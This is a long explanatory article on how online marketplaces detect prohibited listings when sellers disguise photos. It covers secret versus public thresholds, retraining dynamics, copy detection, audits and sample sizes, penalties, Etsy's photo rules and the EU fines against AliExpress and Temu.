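The basic model also leaves out what happens to a seller whose attempt fails. A penalty would make a risky change less attractive, and the full title of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies that lever as audit risk.

Another assumption is that changing the photo doesn't change whether the item is prohibited. This is true of an assault rifle, but some rules ban content in the image itself. If a seller removes a "best seller" badge that Walmart doesn't allow, the lower score is correct because the violation is gone. A marketplace that tightened its threshold to offset such changes would penalise sellers for complying.

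### Sellers who have to guess

Marketplaces don't publish their thresholds, and sellers can't see their listings' scores. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when a platform sets a strict rule because it expects people to adjust to it, but keeps the rule secret.

Suppose the marketplace moves its threshold to 0.5, but sellers believe it is 0.55. Honest sellers with scores between 0.5 and 0.55 leave their photos alone, and those with higher scores edit theirs only until they score below 0.55. The marketplace therefore flags all 400 honest sellers who would have passed if they had known the threshold. It also catches the 20 prohibited listings in the same range.

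Ghalme and colleagues call the difference in error rates the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with a secret rule − error rate with a public rule

With a public threshold of 0.5, the marketplace makes 130 errors in 10,000 decisions (30 misses and 100 wrongful flags). With the secret threshold, it makes 510, which raises the error rate by 3.8 percentage points. Only about 1% of listings have true scores between 0.5 and 0.55, where the real rule and the one sellers imagine disagree. Sellers' mistake about the threshold nevertheless changes the outcome for 4.2% of listings, because sellers aim for a point just inside the boundary they imagine.

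Secrecy provably increases the error rate if the share of outcomes it changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate. In the example, secrecy changes 4.2% of outcomes and the public rule's error rate is 1.3%, so the condition holds. When it doesn't hold, secrecy can reduce the error rate, because people who shouldn't pass may also guess the rule wrong and fail.

They also simulated the effect with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Each simulated applicant inferred the rule from other people's applications and results, then changed details such as available credit. The price of opacity was about 9 points when applicants saw only a few examples, and still about 4 points when they saw 4,096. One applicant would have been approved with her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her details and was refused as a result.

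This is a good argument against combining a strict rule with secrecy, but it counts every error equally. In the example, secrecy prevents 20 misses and causes 400 wrongful flags, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than 20 times as much harm as a wrongful flag. That could be true for working assault rifles but is unlikely for misused badges.

A secret threshold could also do better if it stopped sellers from changing their photos. If the marketplace kept its threshold at 0.7 and no seller changed a photo, it would catch 70 prohibited listings and wrongly flag 100 permitted ones, the same as with a public threshold of 0.5 when every seller responds. But honest sellers would need to lower their scores by a total of 11.5, instead of 71.5, for all their listings to pass. The case for secrecy therefore depends on whether it prevents evasion or only makes it less precise.

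### Giving reasons without giving away the classifier

Hardt and colleagues doubt that a rule can stay secret, because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. A marketplace seller learns little from each attempt, but an operation with hundreds of accounts sees many more outcomes than an honest person selling one rifle, so secrecy may hinder the honest seller more. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research on a similar inequality, in which people learn a hidden rule only from others like themselves and some groups have less to learn from.

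*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) shows that hiding the rule can also hurt the platform, because the platform can't predict what sellers will do when they respond to an outdated rule. In the paper's model, people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the platform's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ describes how much weight older rules keep. When γ is 0.9, that factor is 10. This is a worst-case bound, so a real marketplace wouldn't necessarily make ten times as many mistakes.

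Article 17 of the EU's DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires marketplaces to give sellers reasons for removing or demoting a listing, whether the item is illegal or only breaks the site's own terms. A marketplace therefore can't keep evaders guessing by quietly pushing their listings down the search results.

Explaining why a listing was flagged helps an honest seller correct a photo or write a useful appeal. An explanation that names the item and the rule but omits the classifier's score reveals little to a seller trying to evade detection, although someone who submits many listings can collect many such explanations.

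The theoretical alternative to secrecy is a fully public rule, which would let sellers work out the decision on any version of their listing. No marketplace would consider going that far. For an image classifier, sellers would need access to the model, which would also make it much easier to compute pixel changes that evade it. Publishing the threshold alone would help few honest sellers, because they don't know their scores.

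A better compromise is to explain the ban and the suspected violation, tell sellers what evidence would clear the listing, and keep the scores private. A seller with a hunting rifle can easily supply another photo that shows the model clearly, while a seller with an assault rifle would confirm the violation by doing so. None of the studies above tested this on a marketplace, but it follows from the earlier calculation, in which the stricter threshold worked best when honest sellers could respond more easily than evaders.

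### When retraining settles down

Many platforms respond to changing listings by retraining on recent data, which can turn into a cycle. In the example with a known threshold of 0.5, every seller with a true score between 0.5 and 0.7 lowers their observed score to get under the threshold, so no listing has an observed score in that range. An engineer looking at the data could raise the threshold to 0.7 without changing any decisions. Sellers would then adjust to 0.7, and the number of prohibited listings caught would fall from 70 to 40. The engineer would lower the threshold again, and the cycle would repeat.

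Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied when such cycles end. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is meant to predict. If D(θ) is the mix of listings that appears when the platform uses a model with parameters θ, each round of retraining chooses

θ_next = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ_now)

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that this approach makes assumptions about how smoothly the data change in response to the model and doesn't need to describe what each person gains and gives up.

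Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the mix of listings shifts when the parameters change by one unit, β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the data or the parameters, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, a distance of 0.2 shrinks to at most 0.1 and then to at most 0.05. If it is 1 or more, the distance may never shrink. Retraining therefore settles on a final model when sellers react mildly and the data clearly favour one model.

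The researchers simulated a lender with 18,357 credit records, in which applicants could change three of ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. A version that needs less computation, because it takes only one small training step per round, also settled for small values of ε, although none of its runs met the condition under which it was proved to settle. Such conditions can therefore be stricter than a particular case requires.

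The original theory of performative prediction doesn't directly cover image classifiers. It assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, and the loss of a deep network isn't strongly convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. To apply either version, a marketplace would have to measure how strongly listings change after each update to the classifier.

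Sellers who return may also plan ahead, for example by accepting some removals now to influence the next model. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) handles this by having the platform wait before it acts on new data, which makes such plans less rewarding. However, a marketplace that waits would also respond more slowly to a new disguise.

Even if retraining eventually stops changing the model, the final model may not be the best one. It has the lowest loss on the listings that sellers submit in response to it, but another model might provoke less evasion and do better overall. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the final model is close to the best one when people react only mildly.

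Their simulation also had correct labels for everyone, including people who had changed their features. Marketplaces often lack correct labels for listings that evade detection, because a disguised rifle that nobody reports can enter the training set as a permitted item. Retraining could then converge on a model that keeps missing the same rifles.

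## Defences beyond the image classifier

When a marketplace retrains its classifier, it can avoid repeating old misses by using evidence from outside the classifier, such as images it has already removed, the seller's history and human review. An extra check makes evasion harder only if the seller's existing disguise doesn't also defeat it.

### Recognising photos already removed

Copy detection means recognising that a new image is an edited version of a known one. A marketplace stores a short code for each image it has removed, computes the same kind of code for every upload and checks whether it is close to any stored code.

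One of the simplest codes is made by shrinking a photo to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writing 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. The distance between two photos is the number of digits, out of 64, that differ. Saving a photo again at lower quality might change two or three digits, while an unrelated photo would differ in about half of them. If the marketplace treats any distance up to 10 as a match, it catches the re-saved copy. Cropping moves the content into other squares and changes many more digits, so newer systems compare embeddings from neural networks trained on edited copies.

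*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook used copy detection to check billions of images a day against hundreds of millions of images on which moderators had acted. A moderator's decision on one image could therefore apply to every later copy, without waiting for engineers to update a classifier. When moderators remove an image, the search can also find copies that are already live.

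### The 2021 challenge and newer results

Before 2021, few researchers had published on copy detection, partly because companies that use it prefer to keep their methods secret. Facebook's Image Similarity Challenge provided a large public test that year. Contestants received 1 million reference images and, in the final round, 50,000 edited images, of which only 10,000 came from the reference set. Software made about 60% of the edits, and people with a photo editor made the rest. The edits included cropping, rotating, applying colour filters, adding text and pasting the image onto an unrelated background.

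The measure was micro average precision, which ranks all reported matches by confidence and averages the precision at each correct one, counting missed copies as zero. Suppose there are three copies to find, and a system reports a correct match, then a wrong one, then another correct one. Precision is 1 at the first correct match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56.

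The challenge had two tracks. In the descriptor track, contestants reduced each image to a list of at most 256 numbers, and the organisers compared the lists by distance. In the matching track, contestants could use any method, including slow side-by-side comparisons of two images. DrivenData's *Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge* gives the winning scores as 0.6354 for descriptors and 0.8329 for matching. The organisers' best baseline had scored about 0.37 on the development images.

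Much of that baseline's performance came from a simple correction to the similarity scores. Some pictures resemble almost everything, as many product photos on a white background probably do. The correction subtracts a multiple of the uploaded image's similarity to a known non-match. If two uploads each have a similarity of 0.85 to a removed photo, but the first also has 0.80 with an unrelated photo and the second only 0.30, subtracting the full amount leaves the first with 0.05 and the second with 0.55. Douze and colleagues' version of this correction raised one baseline's score from 0.16 to 0.36.

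*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) reports that severe crops and images pasted into unrelated pictures were the hardest to match, but the winning matcher still found the original about half the time when only 6% to 12% of its area remained. Pixel changes computed to fool a model reduced accuracy relatively little, probably because they targeted different models from those the contestants used. The winner combined up to 33 networks, and its codes for the reference images took up about 900 GB, compared with 1 GB for a descriptor system. A marketplace would more plausibly use descriptors to make a shortlist and run the slow comparison only on those images.

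Meta AI's *Detecting manipulated images* explains that the organisers deliberately made the copies harder to detect than those the company usually saw, so the scores probably understate how well these systems catch ordinary re-uploads. But the scores also come from a smaller collection than a large platform's. Douze and colleagues calculate that a system with 60% recall and 80% precision against 1 million references would have ten times as many false matches against 10 million, cutting its precision to about 29%.

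More recently, Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026) reported 88.7% for matching and 72.6% for descriptors on the challenge's data in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*. Their training method records where each pixel goes during an edit, so the network learns which parts of two images correspond. The improvement over 2021 is hard to judge because scores can depend more on the choice of test images than on the difference between the 2021 and 2026 methods. *D²LV* (2021), the matching winner's paper, lists 90.0% for the full method in a test of its components but 83.3% in the final round.

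Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) report the most relevant result for marketplaces in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, which used product photos from Amazon listings. They searched for edited copies among 98,985 stored images and set each system's threshold to allow one false match in 10 million comparisons. The best system found 75.5% of the copies, but its training data were restricted to non-commercial use. The best system that a business could freely use found 65.0%.

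Each upload is compared with every stored image, so at a rate of one false match in 10 million comparisons, a permitted photo would produce 0.1 false matches on average if 1 million removed images were on file. One million permitted uploads would then produce about 100,000 false matches. Near-copies within the catalogue caused most of the false matches in the test, even though the researchers had already removed 6,015 stored images as duplicates. For example, a manufacturer may photograph a banned rifle and a permitted version in the same pose. A match is therefore a good reason to send a listing to review, but it may not be enough to justify automatic removal.

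### Why a new photo gets through

Copy detection matches pictures that share pixels, such as an existing photo that has been rearranged or recoloured. It is not designed to match separate photos of the same object. If a seller photographs the same rifle again, the viewpoint, light and background all change, and no sequence of ordinary edits turns one photo into the other.

Training reinforces this distinction. Each training image forms its own class with its edited copies, so the network learns to separate two photos of the same object. Papakipos and colleagues found that false matches in the challenge often showed the same object or face from a slightly different angle. Some of those false matches would be useful to a marketplace, but a system loose enough to match new photos of a banned rifle would, like the classifier, also confuse it with many permitted rifles.

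Copy detection therefore works best against sellers who reuse pictures, like the Chinese advertisers whose largest campaign relied mostly on variants of one image. A seller who has the item can take a new photo in a minute. Image generators may make it even easier to get a new picture, because they can produce one that shares no pixels with the removed image, but there is no good evidence on how often sellers of banned goods use them this way.

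Sellers can also test a copy detector by uploading a photo, seeing whether the site blocks it and trying again with a small change. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents a way to make existing image codes harder to evade without retraining the networks behind them, and tests it on eight kinds of code. The method's guarantee covers only changes below a fixed total size, so it wouldn't extend to a heavy crop. Limiting the number of attempts per account would slow this testing whatever edit the seller tries.

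### Evidence outside the photo

Models that process text and images together already use some of the information in a listing besides the image. A marketplace can also check whether the category fits the object, whether the price is plausible for the item described, whether the account shares contact details with a banned one, and how many of the seller's earlier listings it has removed.

Several weak signs can together give strong evidence. In the earlier example, a heavily altered photo was 10 times as common among prohibited listings as among permitted ones, but it raised the chance that a listing was prohibited from 0.1% to only about 1%. Suppose an earlier removal is 20 times as common among prohibited listings, which on its own would raise the chance to about 2%. With both signs, the odds are 10 × 20 / 999, or a chance of about 17%. That would be enough to block a listing if a miss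 were nine times as bad as a wrongful removal.

Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if the signs are independent both among prohibited listings and among permitted ones. If sellers with earlier removals also tend to take poor photos, the second sign partly repeats the first, and 17% is too high.

The same mistake makes combined systems look better at catching evasion than they are. In an invented example, sellers have disguised 200 of 1,000 prohibited listings. Each of two checks misses 10% of the 800 undisguised listings and 60% of the disguised ones, so each check alone misses 80 + 120 = 200 listings. The marketplace flags any listing that either check detects.

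| How the errors are related | Prohibited listings missed by both checks |
|---|---|
| Independent across all listings | 40 |
| Independent among plain listings and among disguised ones | 80 |
| As above for plain listings, but one disguise defeats both checks | 128 |

Both checks are weak against the same sellers, so together they miss more listings than their overall miss rates suggest. Multiplying the two 20% rates gives 4%, or 40 listings. But even if the checks' errors are otherwise unrelated, both miss 8 plain listings and 72 disguised ones. If every disguise that defeats the first check also defeats the second, the second catches no additional disguised listings, and the marketplace misses 120 of them.

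One change can defeat two checks when both depend on the same information. A false category might both keep a listing away from the weapon detector and make its price look normal. A heavy crop can hide an item from both the classifier and the copy detector, particularly if they use the same embeddings. A marketplace can test for this overlap by running each check separately on disguised listings it has already found. If two checks each miss 60% of those listings and their errors are independent, both should miss the same listing about 36% of the time. If the share missed by both is much higher, the second check adds less than it appears to.

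Evidence is most useful when sellers can't change it or would lose buyers by doing so. Sellers can easily alter a photo, but a false price or category drives away buyers, and sellers can't edit the marketplace's own record of past removals. They can avoid that record by opening a new account, so the marketplace has to link accounts before it can use the history. It should also check those links, since honest people can share an address or a computer with a banned seller.

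### Checking what the software cleared

Human reviewers can weigh details that no single check covers, but they normally see only listings that something has flagged. A random audit also shows them listings that nothing has flagged. It takes a lot of time per violation found, but it isn't limited to the kinds of violation the classifier already detects well.

In the first section's example of 1 million listings, the classifier caught 700 prohibited listings at the high threshold and missed 300 among the roughly 999,000 it didn't flag. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged listings would find about three prohibited ones. Scaling up from three gives an estimate of about 300 misses and a recall of 70%. But with so few found, the 95% confidence interval for the misses runs from about 60 to 880, so recall could be anywhere from 44% to 92%. If an audit of 100,000 unflagged listings found 30, the range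 for recall would narrow to between 62% and 78%.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than in ordinary moderation. If they wrongly flag one in 1,000 permitted listings, the smaller audit would flag ten permitted listings and three prohibited ones, so a second reviewer should check every flagged listing. Missed listings are harder to correct, because an auditor will also pass a listing whose photo and description look innocent to everyone except the intended buyers.

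A marketplace can save work by sampling risky categories more heavily, if it weights the results. If auditors check one unflagged listing in 10 in hunting gear and one in 1,000 elsewhere, each prohibited listing they find in hunting gear represents 10 missed listings, and each one they find elsewhere represents 1,000. If they skipped the other categories altogether, they would miss sellers who list prohibited goods in the wrong category.

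Violations found in audits are valuable for retraining because ordinary moderation leaves them out or labels them as permitted. There will be few of them, but engineers can use each one to search for similar images and copies, as Walmart did with its first known violations. Engineers should also keep some of them out of training to test whether the new model detects disguises that weren't in its training data.

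Retraining depends on sellers' photos, and sellers may object to their photos being used this way. PYMNTS's *Etsy Rewrites AI Training Terms After Sellers Close Shops* reports that Etsy published terms in October 2026 allowing it and its partners to train AI on sellers' photos, artwork and descriptions. Some long-standing sellers left. Etsy defended the terms partly by saying it needed them for fraud detection. On November 23 it revised them to rule out models designed to replicate sellers' products, but kept its right to train on sellers' material. A marketplace that wants photos only for screening could avoid much of this dispute by limiting its terms to that purpose.

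### Identity checks and penalties

Detection rates affect how large a penalty has to be. Suppose a seller earns g from a listing that gets through and loses L if caught, and the chance of being caught is r. Trying is unprofitable when

L > g × (1 − r) / r

If a seller makes $900 profit on a banned item and the marketplace catches 90% of attempts, a loss of $100 each time the seller is caught is enough to remove the incentive. If a good disguise lowers the chance of being caught to 20%, the loss has to exceed $3,600. An established shop might lose that much if its account is closed, but the threat of closure does little to deter a seller with a disposable account unless identity checks make new accounts hard to get.

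Escalating penalties, such as a warning, then a suspension, then a permanent ban, suit sellers who break rules by accident but work badly against sellers who spread their listings across accounts. The largest Chinese advertising campaign used almost as many accounts as pictures, so hardly any account would have reached a second penalty. A marketplace can address this by counting violations across linked accounts, or by banning a seller at the first violation when there is clear evidence of deliberate disguise.

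A fixed number of strikes can also be unfair to large honest sellers. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a shop with 10,000 permitted listings would receive about five wrongful flags and lose its account under a three-strike rule based on automated flags. Only violations that a reviewer has confirmed should count, and the seller should be able to appeal before a strike leads to closure.

There is little public evidence on repeat offenders. Modern Retail's *Sellers are cautiously optimistic about Etsy's new labeling policy* reports that Etsy suspended twice as many sellers for breaking its handmade policy in 2023 as in 2022, and removed four times as many listings. These figures measure enforcement, not how many suspended sellers came back or whether the threat of suspension deterred others. They also concern sellers who passed off mass-produced goods as handmade, and sellers of weapons may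 respond differently. Penalties also have no effect unless they are applied, which was one of the European Commission's concerns about AliExpress.

### Rules about the photo itself

A marketplace can also make prohibited items harder to disguise by restricting which photos sellers may use. On October 22, 2026, Etsy announced that most listings must include at least one unedited photo of the actual item against a real background. Inside Retail reports that proactive enforcement should begin in early 2027.

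The rule is a response to misleading AI-generated product photos, not to prohibited goods specifically. According to SMARTmania, Etsy found that many active buyers couldn't tell which goods involved AI, and that this was one of the three main reasons they didn't buy more often. Sellers may still use AI to adjust the lighting or replace the background in their other photos, as long as the item looks as it will when it arrives. TechRadar's *‘Every listing must include at least one photo of the actual item’* adds that the unedited photo doesn't have to come first, and that print-on-demand sellers may use unedited mock-ups from the manufacturer.

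Etsy's *Listing Image Requirements*, last updated in July 2024, already required original photos of the actual product, with exceptions for some customised and printed goods. The main new requirement is that one photo must be unedited.

#### What the rule could add to screening

A rule against editing photos could give an image classifier cleaner input. Adding noise to a picture or digitally covering part of it, as many of the Chinese advertisers did, would break the rule, so a marketplace could ask for another photo without proving that the item is prohibited. For this to work, the marketplace would need to know which photo the seller is presenting as unedited and reject photos that don't show the item clearly.

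A rule requiring original photos would also make copy detection more useful. Two sellers with different items should not have the same unedited photo, so a match between their listings suggests that at least one has broken the rule, even if no moderator has removed the picture before. The rule would have to exempt manufacturers' mock-ups.

The rule wouldn't stop a seller from photographing the item from an unhelpful angle, physically covering part of it or photographing something else. Clubic's *Trop de produits embellis par l'IA* similarly points out that in ordinary fraud, a seller can photograph a good example and send a worse one. A seller of banned goods is already breaking a more serious rule and may not hesitate to break this one. The rule's value therefore depends on whether Etsy can detect edited and generated photos.

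Such detectors will make mistakes. One that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photos would affect about 1 million listings if it checked one genuine photo in each of Etsy's 100 million. Marks that AI generators place in images could help. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images in a machine-readable way, and that systems on the market before August have until December 2, 2026 to comply. But resizing an image or taking a screenshot can strip some kinds of mark. In the same study, detectors for one family of invisible watermarks also wrongly found a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, although the test had only 85 images.

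Etsy's first steps are mild enough to allow for such errors. etailment's *Etsy KI-Regeln* (2026) reports that sellers will see a notice when a new photo looks AI-generated. Buyers can report misleading AI images, but SMARTmania says Etsy is only collecting these reports for now and won't penalise sellers for them. Sellers can appeal if Etsy removes a listing.

#### The burden on honest sellers

Taking one more photo is easy for a seller who has a phone and the item at hand, but the total work across a large site can be substantial. If a tenth of Etsy's 100 million listings lacked a suitable photo and each took five minutes to fix, sellers would spend more than 800,000 hours fixing them. Existing listings have to comply too, which is harder for sellers who keep their stock in storage or make each item to order. Etsy's exceptions cover some of these cases.

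The burden is heavier for some sellers than for others. Inside Retail describes a ban at Madeit, a smaller marketplace for handmade goods, that is stricter than Etsy's rule and effectively excludes AI-generated models, backgrounds and lifestyle scenes. Several Madeit members with disabilities or health difficulties said generative AI had made promotional images easier to produce. Madeit responded by encouraging members to share photography advice, such as how to use phone cameras and inexpensive tripods. Etsy's rule is easier on such sellers because they can keep their AI-edited pictures and add one plain photo.

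Honest sellers may also have to prove that their work is genuine. Madeit's owner, Leina Broughton, told Inside Retail that professional photos can look as suspicious as generated ones. She checks images by eye because she doesn't want to upload members' work to AI-detection software. Madeit also receives verification videos from makers, including one from a new member whose lace was so precise that people might have doubted it was handmade without seeing it made. A marketplace could ask for similar proof only when a listing is already suspicious. This would spare most honest sellers the work and make it much harder for dishonest sellers to rely on disguised photos.

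## Measuring detection when sellers adapt

After adding checks like these, a marketplace needs to know whether fewer prohibited items reach buyers. Removals are easy to count, but the count misses listings that nobody detects. More useful measures use listings still on the site or test items already known to be prohibited.

### Why removals can rise as screening gets worse

In this invented example, more sellers post prohibited goods in the second year, and more of them disguise the items.

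| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited listings posted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Removed before any complaint | 760 | 1,176 |
| Removed after a complaint | 40 | 24 |
| Never found | 200 | 800 |
| Total removals | 800 | 1,200 |
| Share of removals made before a complaint | 95% | 98% |
| Recall before any complaint | 76% | 59% |

Removals rise by half, and a larger share of them happen before anyone complains, yet four times as many prohibited listings get through. Complaints fall because a well-disguised listing mostly attracts people who want the item and so have no reason to report it.

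If A is the number of prohibited listings removed before a complaint, C the number removed after one and U the number never found, then

share removed before a complaint = A / (A + C)

recall before any complaint = A / (A + C + U)

The marketplace doesn't know U, and the first formula leaves it out. eBay's figure of 98.2% blocked at creation also leaves out U, so recall could be high or low.

If removals drop by 30% after a marketplace installs a new rifle classifier, sellers may have stopped trying to sell rifles there, or they may have found a disguise that works. Someone has to look at the listings that passed to find out which.

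### How large a random sample has to be

Random audits can estimate what screening missed, but they have to be large when prohibited items are rare. If 0.1% of live listings are prohibited, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 of them. If the audit finds 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the marketplace would struggle to detect a halving or near-doubling of the rate.

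The approximate sample size for a given precision is

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × m²)

Here p is the share of live listings that are prohibited, and m is the margin of error as a fraction of p. The table uses an assumed p of 0.1% and an assumed time of one minute per check.

| Margin of error | Listings to check | Prohibited listings expected | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15,400 | 15 | 260 hours |
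| ±20% | 96,000 | 96 | 1,600 hours |
| ±10% | 384,000 | 384 | 6,400 hours |

These numbers barely depend on the size of the catalogue, so a sample of 96,000 works about as well for 2.5 billion listings as for 10 million. Measuring a change takes more work because it needs two samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, a marketplace would need to check about 78,000 listings in each sample.

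Even if reviewers check 10,000 listings and find no violations, the true rate could be about 0.03%, which would mean 750,000 prohibited listings on a site as large as eBay.

Targeted sampling reduces the work. Suppose 1 million live listings include 1,000 prohibited ones, and 800 of those are among the 40,000 listings in hunting gear and similar categories. Instead of drawing 10,000 listings at random, the marketplace checks 3,000 in the risky group and 7,000 elsewhere. It then has to weight the results:

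estimated total = (40,000 / 3,000) × violations found in the risky group + (960,000 / 7,000) × violations found elsewhere

Reviewers would expect to find about 60 prohibited listings in the risky group and one or two elsewhere. The standard error of the estimated total falls from 316 to 195, which matches the precision of a simple random sample of about 26,000 listings.

The reviewers find six times as many violations, but the estimate improves by much less. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the one or two violations found outside the risky group, which is also where miscategorised items would be. It therefore makes sense to keep most of this sample outside that group, even though reviewers will find few violations there.

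A sample of live listings also depends on how quickly the marketplace removes things:

prohibited listings live at one time = number that get through per day × average days online

If 100 prohibited listings pass screening each day and stay up for an average of 30 days, 3,000 are live at any time. If faster removal cuts the average to 10 days, only 1,000 are live, even though the classifier is no better. A marketplace should therefore test its classifier on a sample of new listings taken soon after they pass screening, and use a sample of all live listings to measure what buyers can find.

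Outsiders can take live samples too if they have access to the data. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) sets out the marketplace's legally enforceable commitment to let eligible researchers collect public data automatically and request customised datasets. Researchers could use this access to estimate the number of live prohibited listings without relying on the company's removal figures, though they would miss any item they couldn't recognise.

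### Test purchases and planted listings

In a test purchase, an inspector buys a product without revealing who they are and has it examined. This can identify violations that a photo can't show, such as a toy with too much of a restricted chemical. It can also confirm whether a carving is ivory, which researchers studying netsuke on eBay had to judge from pictures.

Test purchases are expensive, so samples are usually small, and the results depend on how inspectors choose the products. If they buy 100 suspicious chargers and 60 fail, that doesn't mean 60% of all chargers on the site are unsafe. Inspectors could estimate that percentage from a random sample of chargers, but the estimate wouldn't apply to the whole catalogue.

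A marketplace or an auditor can test screening by planting listings for prohibited items. Because the testers know that every planted listing is prohibited, they can calculate recall directly. If screening catches 80 out of 100, recall on these tests is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. If 0.1% of listings are prohibited, reviewers would have to check about 100,000 random listings to find 100 prohibited ones.

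This recall figure covers only the disguises the testers thought of. If engineers train on the tests, the figure can rise even if the classifier gets no better at catching sellers' own listings. Testers should therefore keep renewing the tests, using recent violations found by random audits, and report results for plain and altered photos separately. They should also post from both new and established accounts, because a marketplace may check new sellers more strictly. Moderators shouldn't know which listings are tests, and the site has to hide any tests that pass so nobody tries to buy the item.

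### What happens after a detection

A flag protects buyers only if someone acts on it. The share of prohibited listings that a marketplace detects and removes promptly is

recall × share of detected prohibited listings removed promptly

If a classifier has 90% recall and the marketplace promptly removes half of the detected listings, 45% of all prohibited listings are promptly removed. Raising recall to 95% would increase this share to only 47.5%, while promptly removing 90% of detected listings would increase it to 81%.

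A marketplace should publish its slowest delays as well as the median. Suppose nine out of ten detected listings disappear within an hour and one stays up for 30 days. The median is under an hour, but that one listing accounts for nearly all the time that buyers could see the ten listings. The marketplace must also count detected listings that are still live, or the worst delays will be missing.

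The relisting rate is the share of removed items that the same seller offers again within a set period, such as 30 days. A marketplace should calculate it for each seller across all linked accounts. The measured rate will still be too low if software searches for the relisted items, because it will miss those that are disguised well enough. Reviewers could search by hand for each item in a random sample of 200 removed items, which would at least find the disguised items that people can recognise.

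A marketplace needs to measure wrongful removals separately, or it could improve its results just by removing more listings. Appeal data helps but can be misleading. Suppose a site removes 10,000 listings, 500 sellers appeal and 200 win. Then 40% of appeals succeed, and the site has reversed 2% of removals. Neither number is the true error rate, because some sellers with a good case never appeal. A second reviewer could instead recheck 400 random removals. If 10% of those were wrong, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. Precision takes much less work to measure than recall because every removed listing is on record.

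### The AliExpress decision

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risk that people will use them to spread illegal goods, and to take effective measures against it. On July 20, 2026, the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing on both duties (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* reports the Commission's findings that AliExpress had overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal products, and hadn't realistically compared the number of moderators with their workload. AliExpress relied on a single quantitative indicator, which didn't adequately measure whether moderation stopped illegal products from appearing or returning in similar forms. In its own checks, the Commission still found many illegal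 products circulating.

The announcement doesn't specify whether AliExpress's indicator was a count of removals or something else. The criticism would apply to any measure based only on listings a platform has already found.

The Commission also found that many detected products stayed online for several weeks, and that shops AliExpress had penalised for selling illegal goods could keep operating. It found that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. One promoted listing may reach more buyers than hundreds of obscure ones, so it is worth estimating how many people see prohibited listings as well as how many listings there are.

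Sellers on AliExpress could avoid product checks by choosing the wrong category. The company had too few staff to verify categories, and its controls failed to catch wrong ones before listings were published. The Commission concluded that some sellers miscategorized products deliberately to face easier requirements. It didn't publish a rate, so the finding shows that the tactic worked but not how common it was.

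AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), a law firm's summary, argued that the Commission had ignored improvements and voluntary commitments the company had already made. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the Commission relied partly on the company's risk assessments for 2023 and 2024 and found that the breaches lasted until at least June 2025. The decision is therefore better evidence about AliExpress's screening in those years than about its screening now.

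The German broadcaster DW reported that AliExpress planned to appeal, while Jahangir reported that it was reviewing its options. AliExpress also had until October 20 to submit an action plan. By late November 2026, there appeared to be no public report that it had filed an appeal or submitted the plan. If AliExpress met the deadline, the European Board for Digital Services had a month to give an opinion and the Commission then had another month to decide, which would put the decision in about late December.

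### The two Temu findings

On May 28, 2026, the European Commission fined Temu, another Chinese-owned marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site, and so seriously underestimated how often people in the EU would come across illegal products there.

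The Commission's evidence included test purchases by an independent testing organisation, which found that a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium or high safety risks, because they contained chemicals above the legal limit or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also found high rates of non-compliance in the categories they tested.

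This is strong evidence that Temu's assessment was too optimistic, particularly since purchases and official inspections supported the same conclusion. But the announcement doesn't give the percentages, the number of products or how they were selected, so nobody can use it to estimate the share of illegal products on the whole site.

Hancock reports in *EU nimmt Temu-Plan zur Beilegung des Digital-Services-Act-Streits an* that Temu said the investigation concerned an old assessment that didn't reflect its current systems. Temu also said in May it was considering all available options, which left open the possibility of an appeal.

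The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on October 26. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* lists its five parts:

- analyse the risks specific to Temu
- use reliable metrics to test whether its measures reduce those risks
- assess the limits of its content moderation
- examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods
- study how sellers manipulate the site to promote illegal listings

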